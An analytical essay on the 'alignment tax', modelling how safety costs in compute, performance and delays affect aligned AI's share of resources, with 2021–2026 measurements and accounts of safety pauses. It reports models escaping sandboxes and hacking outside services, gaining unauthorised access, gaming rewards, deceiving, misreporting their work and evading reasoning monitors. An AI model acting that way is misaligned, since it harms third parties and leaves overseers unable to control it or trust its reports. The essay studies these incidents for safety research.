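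To stop locust-like values from spreading, a government might have to limit space travel, reproduction or technical progress, and Carlsmith fears that such controls could lead to tyranny or stagnation. He still thinks the best futures would require a good deal of such restraint. A commenter on the talk thought the danger from locusts was smaller, putting the chance that space warfare favours the defender at about 80% and estimating that leaving locusts alone would lose around 20% of the future's value on average. If defenders have the advantage, the aligned side can keep what it has already settled even if it expands more slowly.

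### How low a floor has to be

Suppose a floor counts as harmless if it lowers the aligned share by no more than one percentage point, from 99% to 98%. The odds then fall from 99 to 49, so the cumulative penalty can't exceed ln(99/49), or about 0.70. Dividing this by the number of years gives the highest harmless floor. The table also shows the floors that would leave the aligned side with 90% and 50%. It assumes that the penalty starts at its floor and that nobody restrains anybody.

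| Length of growth | Highest floor that leaves 98%, in points a year | Highest floor that leaves 90% | Highest floor that leaves 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.70 | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 years | 0.070 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| 10,000 years | 0.0070 | 0.024 | 0.046 |

The alignment tax that leads to a given floor depends on how fast resources grow. A tax of 3.5% of output reaches the 98% limit in 100 years if unaligned resources grow at 20% a year, and in 1,000 years if they grow at 2%.

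Routine human approval would far exceed this limit. One minute of a researcher's time for each hour of a $4-an-hour agent's work would cause a penalty of 7.7 points a year at 20% growth, which would end a 99-to-1 lead in about 60 years. To stay within the 98% limit for a century, people could spend only about 3.5 seconds on each hour of the agent's work. That would be enough to approve general policies and check small samples, but not to understand every plan, as in Byrnes's example. Automated checking that permanently used 5% of all computing would also exceed the limit, but only slightly, with a penalty of about one point a year.

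Byrnes's point about obeying the law and Dai's about deference don't imply a particular minimum tax. If honouring users' mistakes reduced output by 1%, a 20% growth rate would fall by 0.2 percentage points a year, which would be harmless for a century. The penalty could be far larger if people sometimes lost as badly as Dai would at chess. Carlsmith's locusts matter mainly over the longest periods, since they would need time to arise and spread through space. Over 10,000 years, a growth advantage of one part in 14,000 a year would be enough to exceed the limit.

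## What alignment has cost in performance and compute

Optimists expect the alignment tax to fall, while pessimists expect it to stop falling at some point or to rise. Researchers have measured parts of the tax since 2021, which provides some evidence of how it has changed. But they measured different parts of it, in very different models and against different baselines.

### Early measurements, 2021 and 2022

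The first measurements are dated because they were made on models far weaker than today's, but they still show how the performance loss depended on model size and training method.

Askell, Bai and colleagues tried a very mild form of alignment at Anthropic in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They put 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in total, before every question. In each conversation, an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. A language model tends to continue a text in the same style, so this was enough to make it behave more like the assistant. The team tested models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, with and without the conversations.

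On two coding tests, the small models did worse with the conversations, which seemed to confuse them, while the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better. On Lambada, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, models of every size scored slightly lower with the conversations, but changing the format of the questions affected scores much more.

The conversations also used extra compute every time a model read them. Askell and colleagues avoided this by training a copy of the model to answer as if it had already read them, so the extra compute was needed only once, during training. People who compared the two versions preferred the original only about 53% of the time. The team warned that stronger forms of alignment might still carry a high alignment tax, and none of the 14 conversations showed the assistant refusing to help with something harmful.

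OpenAI used a stronger method and found a clear loss. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three steps. First, they trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that contractors had written. Then contractors ranked several answers to the same request, and the researchers trained a second model to predict those rankings. Finally, they trained GPT-3 to produce answers that the second model scored highly.

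This practice made the model worse on several standard tests. The team reduced the drop in scores by mixing in more of the ordinary text GPT-3 was originally trained on. The table gives scores for the largest model, with 175 billion parameters. "With examples" means the model received some worked examples before each question.

| Test | GPT-3 | After feedback training | With ordinary text mixed in |
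|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD v2), with examples | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| The same, without examples | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| Questions that need reasoning about a passage (DROP), with examples | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| The same, without examples | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation, with examples | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| The same, without examples | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

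Mixing in ordinary text removed all of the loss in the first row but only 15% of the loss in the fourth. Before this fix, the largest model lost the most on all three tests with examples. On SQuAD, it lost 18 points, while the models with 1.3 and 6 billion parameters lost 10 or 11. After the fix, losses no longer varied consistently with model size.

The alignment training took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, adding about 1.6% to the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. Jan Leike's higher guess of 5–20% for the development tax also covered wages and researchers' time.

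The total loss of performance is a poor measure of how much was lost to safety. When contractors ranked answers for training, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness, so a rival that cared only about pleasing customers would have lost most of that performance too.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained Anthropic's models to be helpful and harmless, then averaged their scores on seven standard tests. The training lowered the scores of small models. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher than before when the prompt included no examples, and about the same when it included some. The team's answer to whether alignment training compromises the abilities of large models was "an almost-categorical no". AE Studio relies partly on this result in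 its case for a negative alignment tax.

Since the gain disappeared when the models saw examples, the training may mostly have helped them recognize what kind of answer a question required. The results on computer code are consistent with this. Feedback training improved the largest model's code, but giving the model a couple of examples instead improved it slightly more, and a rival could do that without any alignment training. Bai and colleagues also noted that they had collected the feedback from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, which may have made it suit large models better than small ones.

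Another of their experiments varied the weight given to harmlessness when training models to judge answers, as in OpenAI's second step. When harmlessness had ten times its usual weight, the smallest model's accuracy at judging helpfulness fell by 7.4%, and the largest model's by only 1.5%. This is better evidence that large models can combine helpfulness and harmlessness with little loss of performance, because the models had learned to be helpful under both weightings. But the experiment tested judging answers, which is easier than writing them.

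### Reasoning models since 2025

Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety training can damage this ability. In *Safety Tax* (2025), Huang, Hu and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology took s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model that other researchers had already trained to reason, and trained it further on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals.

They tried two sets of refusals. In one, the same short reasoning came before every refusal. In the other, from an earlier dataset called SafeChain, the model worked through each request at length. They then tested the model on competition mathematics, a broader set of mathematics problems and doctoral-level science questions. They also asked it 1,000 new harmful questions and had another model judge how many of its answers were harmful.

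| Version of the model | Average score on the reasoning tests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before it learned to reason | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After it learned to reason | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on long refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Then trained on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Training on short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at these tests than it was before it learned to reason. Training on long refusals lowered its score by seven points, and the model still answered nearly a third of the harmful questions. Either kind of training took at most 15 minutes on eight processors, so the development tax was tiny, but the performance tax was large.

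Learning to reason had undone much of the model's earlier safety training. If each new ability does this, developers will have to repeat safety training for every generation of models. Whether this happens may depend on the training method, though. This model learned by imitating worked solutions, whereas the researchers at Duke University and Amazon avoided such a loss by rewarding correct answers.

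Huang and colleagues repeated the science test with two other models built on the same original model. All three lost between 14 and 24 percentage points after training on the short refusals. Results varied more after training on the long refusals. A DeepSeek model lost one point, or two questions, and its share of harmful answers fell from 51% to 42%. A model called LIMO lost eight points, and its share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

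The researchers suspect that the DeepSeek model lost so little because the long refusals, written by a related DeepSeek model, resembled its own reasoning. A later paper, *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), applies this idea by rewriting the safety examples to fit the model before training on them. It also describes an alternative that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning and trains the others for safety. *SAVeR²* (2026) first teaches the model to reason about safety, then selects examples of moderate difficulty and rewards the model for answers a program can check.

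Huang's seven-point and 31-point losses are best seen as what can happen when nobody tries to prevent them. The team trained the model only on refusals, while a company would probably mix in mathematics and science, as OpenAI did with ordinary text. The competition mathematics test also has only 30 problems, so a ten-point drop means three more wrong answers. But the long refusals lowered this model's score on all three tests, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. The result contradicts the original SafeChain paper, which found that the same kind of training improved some reasoning scores.

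Researchers disagree about whether some loss is inevitable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as the general performance that safety training "will inevitably sacrifice". The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that different studies measure different aspects of the trade-off, and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss. That seems wiser, because the loss in Huang's experiments ranged from one point to 31 depending on the model and the refusals. *SAVeR²* defines the tax so that it can never be negative, counting any drop in reasoning as a tax and any improvement as no tax.

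### One safeguard measured twice

Anthropic has published overhead figures for two generations of a safeguard it calls Constitutional Classifiers. These classifiers are separate programs, usually small language models, that monitor conversations and stop the main model from giving dangerous help, for example with chemical or biological weapons. They run whenever customers use the model, so the overhead recurs.

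An early prototype refused too many requests and used a lot of compute, according to Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Constitutional Classifiers* (3 February 2025). The research paper of the same title (2025) gives figures for an improved version, which added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Part of the improvement came from building the classifiers on a smaller model.

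*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared the old design with three newer ones. The refusal rates are for real traffic and may include some justified refusals.

| Design | Extra compute, with the old design as 100 | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Old design | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 0.036% |
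| Final design | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The safeguard's compute use first rose by 50%, when the team had one classifier read requests and answers together. The old design judged answers without seeing the requests, and the team found that this left weaknesses.

To reduce compute, the team had a smaller model screen every conversation and pass about a tenth of them to the larger classifier. Together with newer models and better engineering, this cut compute by a factor of 5.4. The final design replaced the smaller model with a probe, a simple formula that looks for signs of danger in numbers the main model has already calculated. In an example using Google's Gemma models, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or piece of a word), while a small separate model needs about 8 billion. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and compute fell by another factor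 of eight.

The final design adds about 0.8% to compute, assuming the old design in this comparison used the same extra compute as the 2025 version. On that assumption, the extra compute fell 29-fold between February 2025 and January 2026, equivalent to halving every 2.3 months.

At first, the classifiers used about 19% of the total compute for running the model. If compute were the only limit on output and unaligned resources grew at 20% a year, aligned resources would grow 3.8 percentage points a year more slowly. If the classifiers' fraction of compute kept halving at the same pace, the cumulative penalty would be about 0.01, and an aligned side with 99% of resources would lose almost nothing. If the fraction instead stayed at 0.8%, the penalty would be about 0.16 points a year, which would have little effect over a century but would erase a 99-to-1 lead in about 2,800 years.

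Two measurements can't show whether the alignment tax will keep halving, has reached its floor, or will rise again when attackers find new weaknesses. Another rise is realistic because a newly discovered weakness had already raised the tax by half in the intermediate designs.

Some of the savings also can't be repeated. The probe already uses almost no compute, and nearly all the remaining compute goes to the larger classifier. To save much more, Anthropic would have to make that classifier more efficient or send it even less traffic. The company also had a particular reason to reduce this overhead, because the old version's compute use and refusals had limited its usefulness in real products. Overhead that a company targets probably falls faster than other overhead.

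How far refusals fell depends on the baseline. In Cunningham and colleagues' side-by-side comparison, the final design refused 0.05% of requests and the old design 0.073%, a fall of about a third. They also compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, which suggests a nearly eightfold fall. The final design refuses about 40% more requests than the one immediately before it, an increase that is slight in absolute terms and that Anthropic accepted in return for much less compute.

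### The tax required and the tax paid

Companies can monitor a reasoning model by reading the reasoning it writes, as long as that reasoning stays readable and reflects how the model reaches its answers. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI studied how much compute it takes to keep reasoning readable. It broadly found that a developer can get more readable reasoning at the same level of ability by using more compute. It later reported lower monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, its 2026 flagship model, meaning that the model's reasoning is less useful for catching misbehaviour.

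Keeping reasoning readable may now require developers to give up more, or OpenAI may have settled for less readable reasoning. The tax required is the least developers would have to give up, using known methods, to make a system of a given ability meet a given safety standard. The tax paid is what they actually give up, so it can fall if they lower their standards, even while the tax required stays the same or rises.

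In Huang's results, training s1.1-32B on long refusals instead of short ones cuts the loss on reasoning tests from 31 points to seven, a fall of about three-quarters, but raises the share of harmful answers from 0.8% to 30.8%. A company that switched to the long refusals would therefore reduce its alignment tax by accepting a less safe model, not by finding a more efficient way to make it safe. Developers can also give up more performance than they need to, as with the LIMO model, which lost eight points and became no safer.

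The classifiers look more like a real fall in the tax required, because Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* describes the new system as more robust and less likely to refuse than the old one. But Anthropic organised the tests itself, and they covered only one kind of danger. Safeguards against other dangers would add to the tax.

Commercial pressure tends to keep the alignment tax that developers accept low, however high a tax alignment requires. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that developers might not adopt a technique with a high tax, and *Alignment Pretraining* makes the same point about techniques that are complicated to implement. The methods used in commercial models are therefore mostly low-tax ones. If some future danger requires a high-tax method, the tax on methods already in use will be a poor guide to how high that tax is.

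A method may have a low alignment tax because it changes very little in the model. *EvalSafetyGap* discusses the hypothesis that some safety training alters a model's refusals more readily than its underlying knowledge and reasoning. Where this is true, the model keeps its abilities, but the safety may be easy to remove. The survey finds evidence for this in some models, but says the evidence doesn't show that safety as a whole is just an added filter.

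The growth penalty depends on how much output a company actually devotes to safety, so a company that devotes too little does grow faster. But the aligned side can still end up with a smaller share of resources. Suppose that proper safety requires 5% of output, but aligned developers devote only 1%, and 2% of their systems turn out to be misaligned as a result. If unaligned resources grow at 20% a year, the lower spending adds 0.8 percentage points to the aligned side's annual growth. But if the aligned side seemed to hold 99% of resources, it really holds 97%, which is about 33 times what the unaligned side holds instead of 99 times. Making up for this would take almost 140 years of faster growth, even if no more systems turned out to be misaligned.

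### A measurement that would settle it

The results from 2021 to 2026 measure different alignment taxes, so they don't form a single series. Askell's team measured the tax for sounding like a good assistant, Ouyang's for following instructions, Huang's for refusing harmful requests and Cunningham's for adding a filter for particular topics. Some of these taxes are in test points and others in compute or refused requests, and none includes delays before release. The baseline is sometimes a raw language model, sometimes a reasoning model before safety training and sometimes an older safeguard. Apart from Huang's university team, the researchers were measuring their own companies' models.

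None of these studies compares the growth of aligned and unaligned actors, and test scores are a weak substitute. A model that scores seven points lower on hard science and mathematics questions might be just as good at answering customers' emails, or it might be useless for the most profitable research.

A better way to measure the tax would be to train two copies of the same model on equal budgets, one only to be capable and helpful and the other to meet a safety standard as well. Both would do the same realistic work, with the
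safe version running under its usual safeguards. The tax would be the extra compute the safe version needed to match the other, as Leike proposed. Companies can already make such pairs. Bai's team trained a version of its model for helpfulness alone and found that this version was far easier to provoke into harmful answers.

Outside testers would have to set the safety standard and try new attacks on every generation of models, so that developers couldn't lower the alignment tax by accepting less safety or preparing for an old test. Since more capable models can do more damage, the testers would need to measure how much performance and compute each generation gives up to meet the old standard, and how much it gives up to meet the standard its own abilities call for. The first amount could fall for years while the second rose.

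The test would also have to be very precise. With unaligned growth of 20% a year, a permanent tax of 0.35% of output is enough to reduce an aligned share from 99% to 98% in a thousand years. To detect a difference of 0.35 percentage points between two models' scores, researchers might need about 160,000 questions per model, whereas Huang's science test had 198. A company's ordinary traffic would provide enough requests, but the company couldn't safely offer the public a model with no safety training, so the comparison would have to use harmless tasks under supervision.

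To measure the effect on growth, a company could introduce an expensive safeguard for randomly chosen business customers first, then compare their spending over the following year with that of its other business customers. The comparison would include the loss of customers who leave because of higher prices or more refusals, which isn't included in compute figures. But it would measure the penalty for companies, not for aligned systems competing with an unaligned AI that controls its own resources.

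Repeating the measurements over several generations would show whether the tax was approaching zero or a floor. For example, in a third measurement of the classifiers, a year after the second, their overhead would be only 0.02% of the model's compute if the halving had continued, but about 0.8% if the overhead had reached its floor.

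## What safety has cost in time

Measurements of performance and compute leave out the time a developer loses when it stops work to make a system safe. Jan Leike's time-to-deployment tax covers only part of that loss, the wait before a finished model goes on sale. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic halted parts of their work over safety and published some details.

### How a delay adds to the penalty

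If aligned developers stop growing for L years while unaligned resources keep growing at rate g, the growth penalty equals g during the stop. The cumulative penalty therefore rises by g × L, and the log odds fall by the same amount. If the stop affects only a fraction f of the work that produces growth, the loss is f × g × L.

If resources triple every year, g is ln 3, or about 1.10. A complete two-week stop adds about 0.04 to the cumulative penalty. This lowers the odds by about 4%, from 99 to 95, and the share from 99% to 98.96%. If aligned developers stop for two weeks every year, the effect equals a constant penalty of 4.2 points a year, and a 99-to-1 lead disappears after about 109 years. By then they will have been stopped for a total of 4.2 years, which is how long it takes resources to grow 99-fold. Resources couldn't triple every year for a century, so the 109 years is mainly useful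 for comparing delays. If resources grew by only 20% a year, the same yearly stop would take about 655 years to erase the lead.

A delay that recurs with every model doesn't necessarily accumulate. If testing makes each model three months late but work on the next one continues in the meantime, the developer stays three months behind. With resources tripling yearly, that lowers the log odds by 0.27 in total, however many models are delayed. Pausing development puts the developer further behind each time. Even the two-year delay that Eliezer Yudkowsky thought a careful project might need would, if it happened only once, cut the odds to a ninth, lowering a 99% share to 92%.

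### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI responded by no longer running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored limited code execution, then decided project by project what could resume.

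OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. The two-week pause applied only to the latest models intended for release, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. OpenAI delayed its largest planned run for longer, while smaller-scale training continued. It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), but was still holding back some small experimental runs on 1 September. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not quantify either.

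The second pause was shorter but covered more. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to be offline during training found a way to reach a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitors raised the alarm after 15 minutes and the run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and any use of tools by its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

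Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and some succeeded. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that one of the flaws they found was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. OpenAI's rivals can now use the repaired version without having lost any time.

The two pauses lasted 25 days in total. If OpenAI's resources would otherwise have tripled in a year, and the pauses had stopped all of that growth, OpenAI would have lost about 0.075 in log odds. A loss of that size every year would end a 99-to-1 lead in about 61 years. The real loss was probably much smaller, because OpenAI could keep selling its existing models. But the calculation leaves out the extra wait for the largest run and for individual projects.

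The August pause also led to ongoing use of compute for monitoring. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the model activity it monitors. A company that had a fixed supply of compute and monitored everything would use a sixth of that supply on monitoring, losing two weeks' worth of work every twelve weeks. OpenAI monitors only some of its work, and Anthropic's classifiers show that this kind of overhead can fall quickly. If it doesn't fall, the monitoring could easily end up taking more time from other work than the pause did.

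### The release that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but announced on 28 September that it wouldn't. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond what it was authorised to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that with safety and alignment "there's a trade-off". The model was less likely to put in less effort when a task became difficult, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

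The scrapped GPT-6.1 release is the clearest case of time lost to alignment in 2026, because the problem was the model's own behaviour. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, nearly two months after OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1. The delay was fairly short. Customers waited between a few weeks and nearly two months longer than planned for an upgrade, and could use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime.

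It isn't clear how much the wait improved safety. According to OpenAI's safety report, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 performed about as well as GPT-6 on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz thinks similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects the tests to become more misleading as models improve. GPT-6.2 may still be much safer than GPT-6.1 would have been. But OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 partly because of inaccurate reporting, and it doesn't seem to have fully solved that problem in two months.

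### Anthropic's stops and reassigned staff

In February, well before that summer's incidents, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had begun to game its rewards, according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). One sign was that the model wrote notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that never mentioned one.

By spring, Anthropic was making training environments, the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, faster than it could check them. A person had to judge each environment that the automated checks flagged, and problems were appearing faster than staff could fix them. In April, the company froze all changes to its environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated those only once they were fixed. Even then, reviewers sometimes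 dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

Also in April, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their earlier work.

The next pauses followed three incidents, disclosed on 30 July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during external tests. Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its internal ones. It also paused the riskier training environments for several weeks. By 31 August, both sets of tests and most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments remained paused pending manual review or a better monitor. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* describes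 this training pause as smaller than OpenAI's.

Anthropic tested what can happen without such checks by training a model on 80 environments where it knew models could cheat. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own rewards. The original model and several of Anthropic's public models behaved much better. This is good evidence that flawed environments can produce dangerous behaviour. It doesn't show how much the April freeze helped, because all 80 environments were flawed, compared with perhaps one in ten in Anthropic's normal training.

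### What the stops cost aligned AI

These cases suggest that safety took more time in 2026 than before, though part of the apparent rise may be due to better reporting. Anthropic publicly described its February and April measures only at the end of August, after the incidents gave it a reason to. Similar stops in earlier years may have gone unreported.

Some of the lost time also wasn't an alignment tax, because even a company that cared only about profit would want to stop its models from hacking strangers, and would protect its own software and customer data. An unaligned AI with its own computers would need security too. But better security wouldn't have fixed every problem. Anthropic attributed its incidents partly to the models themselves, which seemed to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet and were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task.

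Most of the developers that gained on OpenAI and Anthropic during these stops were also trying to build aligned AI. Suppose a company with a third of the aligned side's resources stops completely for two weeks while everyone else's resources grow at a rate that triples them in a year. The company loses 4% relative to everyone else, but the aligned side loses about 1.4% relative to unaligned AI. The aligned side loses less if the company's customers switch to another aligned developer.

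A stop can also prevent a larger loss of share than it causes, by keeping misaligned systems out of use. Starting from a 99% share, a two-week stop by the whole aligned side reduces its share as much as if about one part in 2,300 of its resources turned out to be controlled by misaligned AI. The stop is a net gain if it prevents a larger loss than that. Nobody knows whether the 2026 stops did, but the threshold is low enough to make a pause after a serious warning look like a small sacrifice.

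### Who will pay for a delay

Companies have been more willing to carry out a short pause than to promise one. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause training powerful models if it could no longer control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Under its new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports. A company six months ahead can pause for three months and still have the best model, but one level with its rivals would fall behind at once. If those rivals are less careful, AI may end up less safe.

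Anthropic nevertheless paused some of its training that summer. The pause is consistent with its policy if the company will accept a few weeks' delay to fix a known problem but not an open-ended delay that its rivals don't share. OpenAI's pauses fit the same pattern, since both followed incidents and ended within weeks.

If delays are longer, Anthropic and OpenAI both want others to slow down too. On 31 August, Anthropic called for a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate the industry's pace. On 9 September, OpenAI argued for mandatory national safety requirements based on what a model can do (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Later that month, the chief executives of both companies called for slower development.

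If all developers stop together, their relative shares don't change, as with any tax that falls equally on all of them. A national law would have this effect only among the companies it covers, and foreign developers could keep going. An unaligned AI with its own resources could also keep going, but a shared stop would slow it too as long as it depends on the big developers for better models.

AI companies kept competing despite the calls for a slower pace. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it advertised higher scores than Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the price. Anthropic was days away from selling shares to the public. Investors might tolerate a delay that every company had to accept, but a company that delayed alone would have a harder time explaining it to them.

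### Signs of a falling or rising time cost

One year of stops is too little to establish a trend, so the next table shows what happens if the alignment tax falls, holds steady or rises. All three cases start with a complete two-week stop in the first year and a 99% share for aligned AI, and assume that resources triple every year.

| Length of the yearly stop | Share after 10 years | Parity |
|---|---|---|
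| Halves every year | 98.9% | never |
| Stays at two weeks | 98.5% | after about 109 years |
| Grows by two weeks every year | 91% | in the 15th year |

Some of the problems behind the 2026 stops should take less time to handle in future, while others could take more. A company that has rebuilt its test environments securely can reuse most of that work, so securing them should take less time. Checking new training environments could take longer every year if companies keep producing them faster than people can review them. Anthropic wrote after the summer's incidents that as models advance, it gets harder to monitor them and prevent them from gaming their rewards.

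Telling these paths apart would require companies to publish how long each stop lasted, how much of their work it affected, and whether the cause was a security flaw or the model's behaviour. They would also need to record the release date planned before any safety problem appeared, and whether they later made up the lost time. If the tax were falling, each generation of models would lose fewer weeks to safety under standards at least as strict as before. If the lost weeks fell only because companies had started releasing models like GPT-6.1, the tax paid would have fallen without any change in the tax required.

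Outside reviewers would have to check the standards. In a 2026 pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its product safeguards, but as of October the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes.

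## How the timing and extent of growth change the loss

A complete two-week stop lowers aligned developers' odds by about 4% if unaligned resources are tripling every year, but by only about 0.1% if they grow at 3% a year. The loss from any alignment tax depends on growth in the same way. Two people who agree on how quickly the alignment tax will fall can therefore still expect very different final shares if they disagree about how much growth will happen while the tax is high.

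### Counting doublings instead of years

Since δ = τg, the cumulative penalty is

Δ = ∫ τ(t) × g(t) dt.

This adds up the tax over time, giving more weight to periods when unaligned resources grow faster. If the tax is constant and unaligned resources grow by a factor G, the total is τ × ln G. The odds then halve every 1/τ doublings of unaligned resources, or every 20 doublings for a 5% tax. They halve whether those 20 doublings take about 460 years, at 3% annual growth, or 20 months, with resources doubling every month.

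Suppose the tax starts at 20% and halves every two years. If unaligned resources grow steadily at 3% a year, the cumulative penalty is only 0.017. If they instead grow at a continuous rate of 3 a year for the first three years, and at 3% a year after that, the cumulative penalty is about 1.1. A continuous rate of 3 multiplies resources by roughly 20 each year, or about 8,000 over the three years. The table also shows the same burst of growth ten years later.

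| Growth of unaligned resources | Cumulative penalty | Final share, starting from 99% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady 3% a year | 0.017 | 99.0% | 49.6% |
| Burst in the first three years | 1.1 | 97.0% | 24.5% |
| Same burst, ten years later | 0.05 | 98.9% | 48.7% |

Waiting ten years removes about 95% of the penalty, because by then the tax has fallen to 0.6%. A delay that applies to everyone can therefore protect the aligned share, even though it slows aligned developers too.

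The example assumes that the tax falls at the same speed however fast the economy grows. But if AI research drives the fast growth, safety research may speed up too. Growth during the burst is 100 times as fast as in the steady case. If safety research sped up by the same factor, the tax would halve about once a week and the penalty would again be 0.017. If it sped up only tenfold, the penalty would be about 0.17, and an aligned side that started with half of all resources would end up with 46% of them. Some safety work, such as reading done by people or the long test runs that Chen and colleagues described, is hard to speed up a hundredfold.

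### A tax that peaks during an intelligence explosion

In an intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI, and the improved systems do this faster. Owen Cotton-Barratt expects the alignment tax to peak when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent, which could be in the middle of such an explosion. Suppose the tax is 30% for two years and negligible before and after.

| Growth of unaligned resources during the peak | Cumulative penalty | Final share, starting from 99% | Starting from 50% |
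|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 0.018 | 99.0% | 49.6% |
| Double every year | 0.42 | 98.5% | 40% |
| Double every month | 5.0 | 40% | 0.7% |

In the last row, two years cost as much as a century of the constant 5-point penalty.

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a speculative essay from the research organisation Forethought, gives some idea of which row is realistic. Forethought estimates that physical capital, such as machines and factories, would double about once a year after AGI arrives. The essay's author would bet against monthly doubling at that point, but later added that very fast doubling is more plausible once AI has finished rapidly improving its own software.

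AI could become much more capable before there are many more factories and power plants. If the tax peaks and falls before that physical growth, aligned AI loses about as little as in the first row. If the tax is still high when robots are building more robots, the loss could be as large as in the second or third row. But a more capable AI is itself a resource, since it can earn money, design weapons or persuade people, so counting only physical resources may understate the danger of a software explosion.

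### How acceleration widens a lead

In the cases so far, the two sides' growth rates differ only because of the tax. Forethought's essay describes growth in which the larger side grows faster because it is larger. The essay is about whether the country that leads in AI could eventually produce more than 99% of the world's output without attacking anyone.

Under ordinary exponential growth, two economies that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. If the American economy starts eight times as large as the British one, it stays eight times as large. But AGI would let a country turn output into more labour by building computers and robots, and this labour would produce more output, so growth could keep speeding up. Forethought notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. In Forethought's simplest model, a country's growth rate is proportional to its output,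 and countries neither trade nor copy one another's technology.

Suppose one country starts with 60% of output and 6% annual growth, and another starts with 40% and 4%. In this model, the first country has 69% of their combined output after 10 years, 86% after 15 and 98% after 16.5. Soon afterwards, its modeled output becomes infinite, so real growth would have to slow down before then.

If aligned and unaligned AI had separate economies like these, a large aligned majority would gain share under almost any alignment tax. With a 20% tax, the aligned side would grow faster if it had more than 1.25 times the unaligned side's resources, or about 56% of the total. Its share would rise towards 100% if it started above that level and fall towards zero if it started below. An aligned side with 99% of resources would still grow faster with a tax of almost 99%, but one with half would fall behind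 with any tax.

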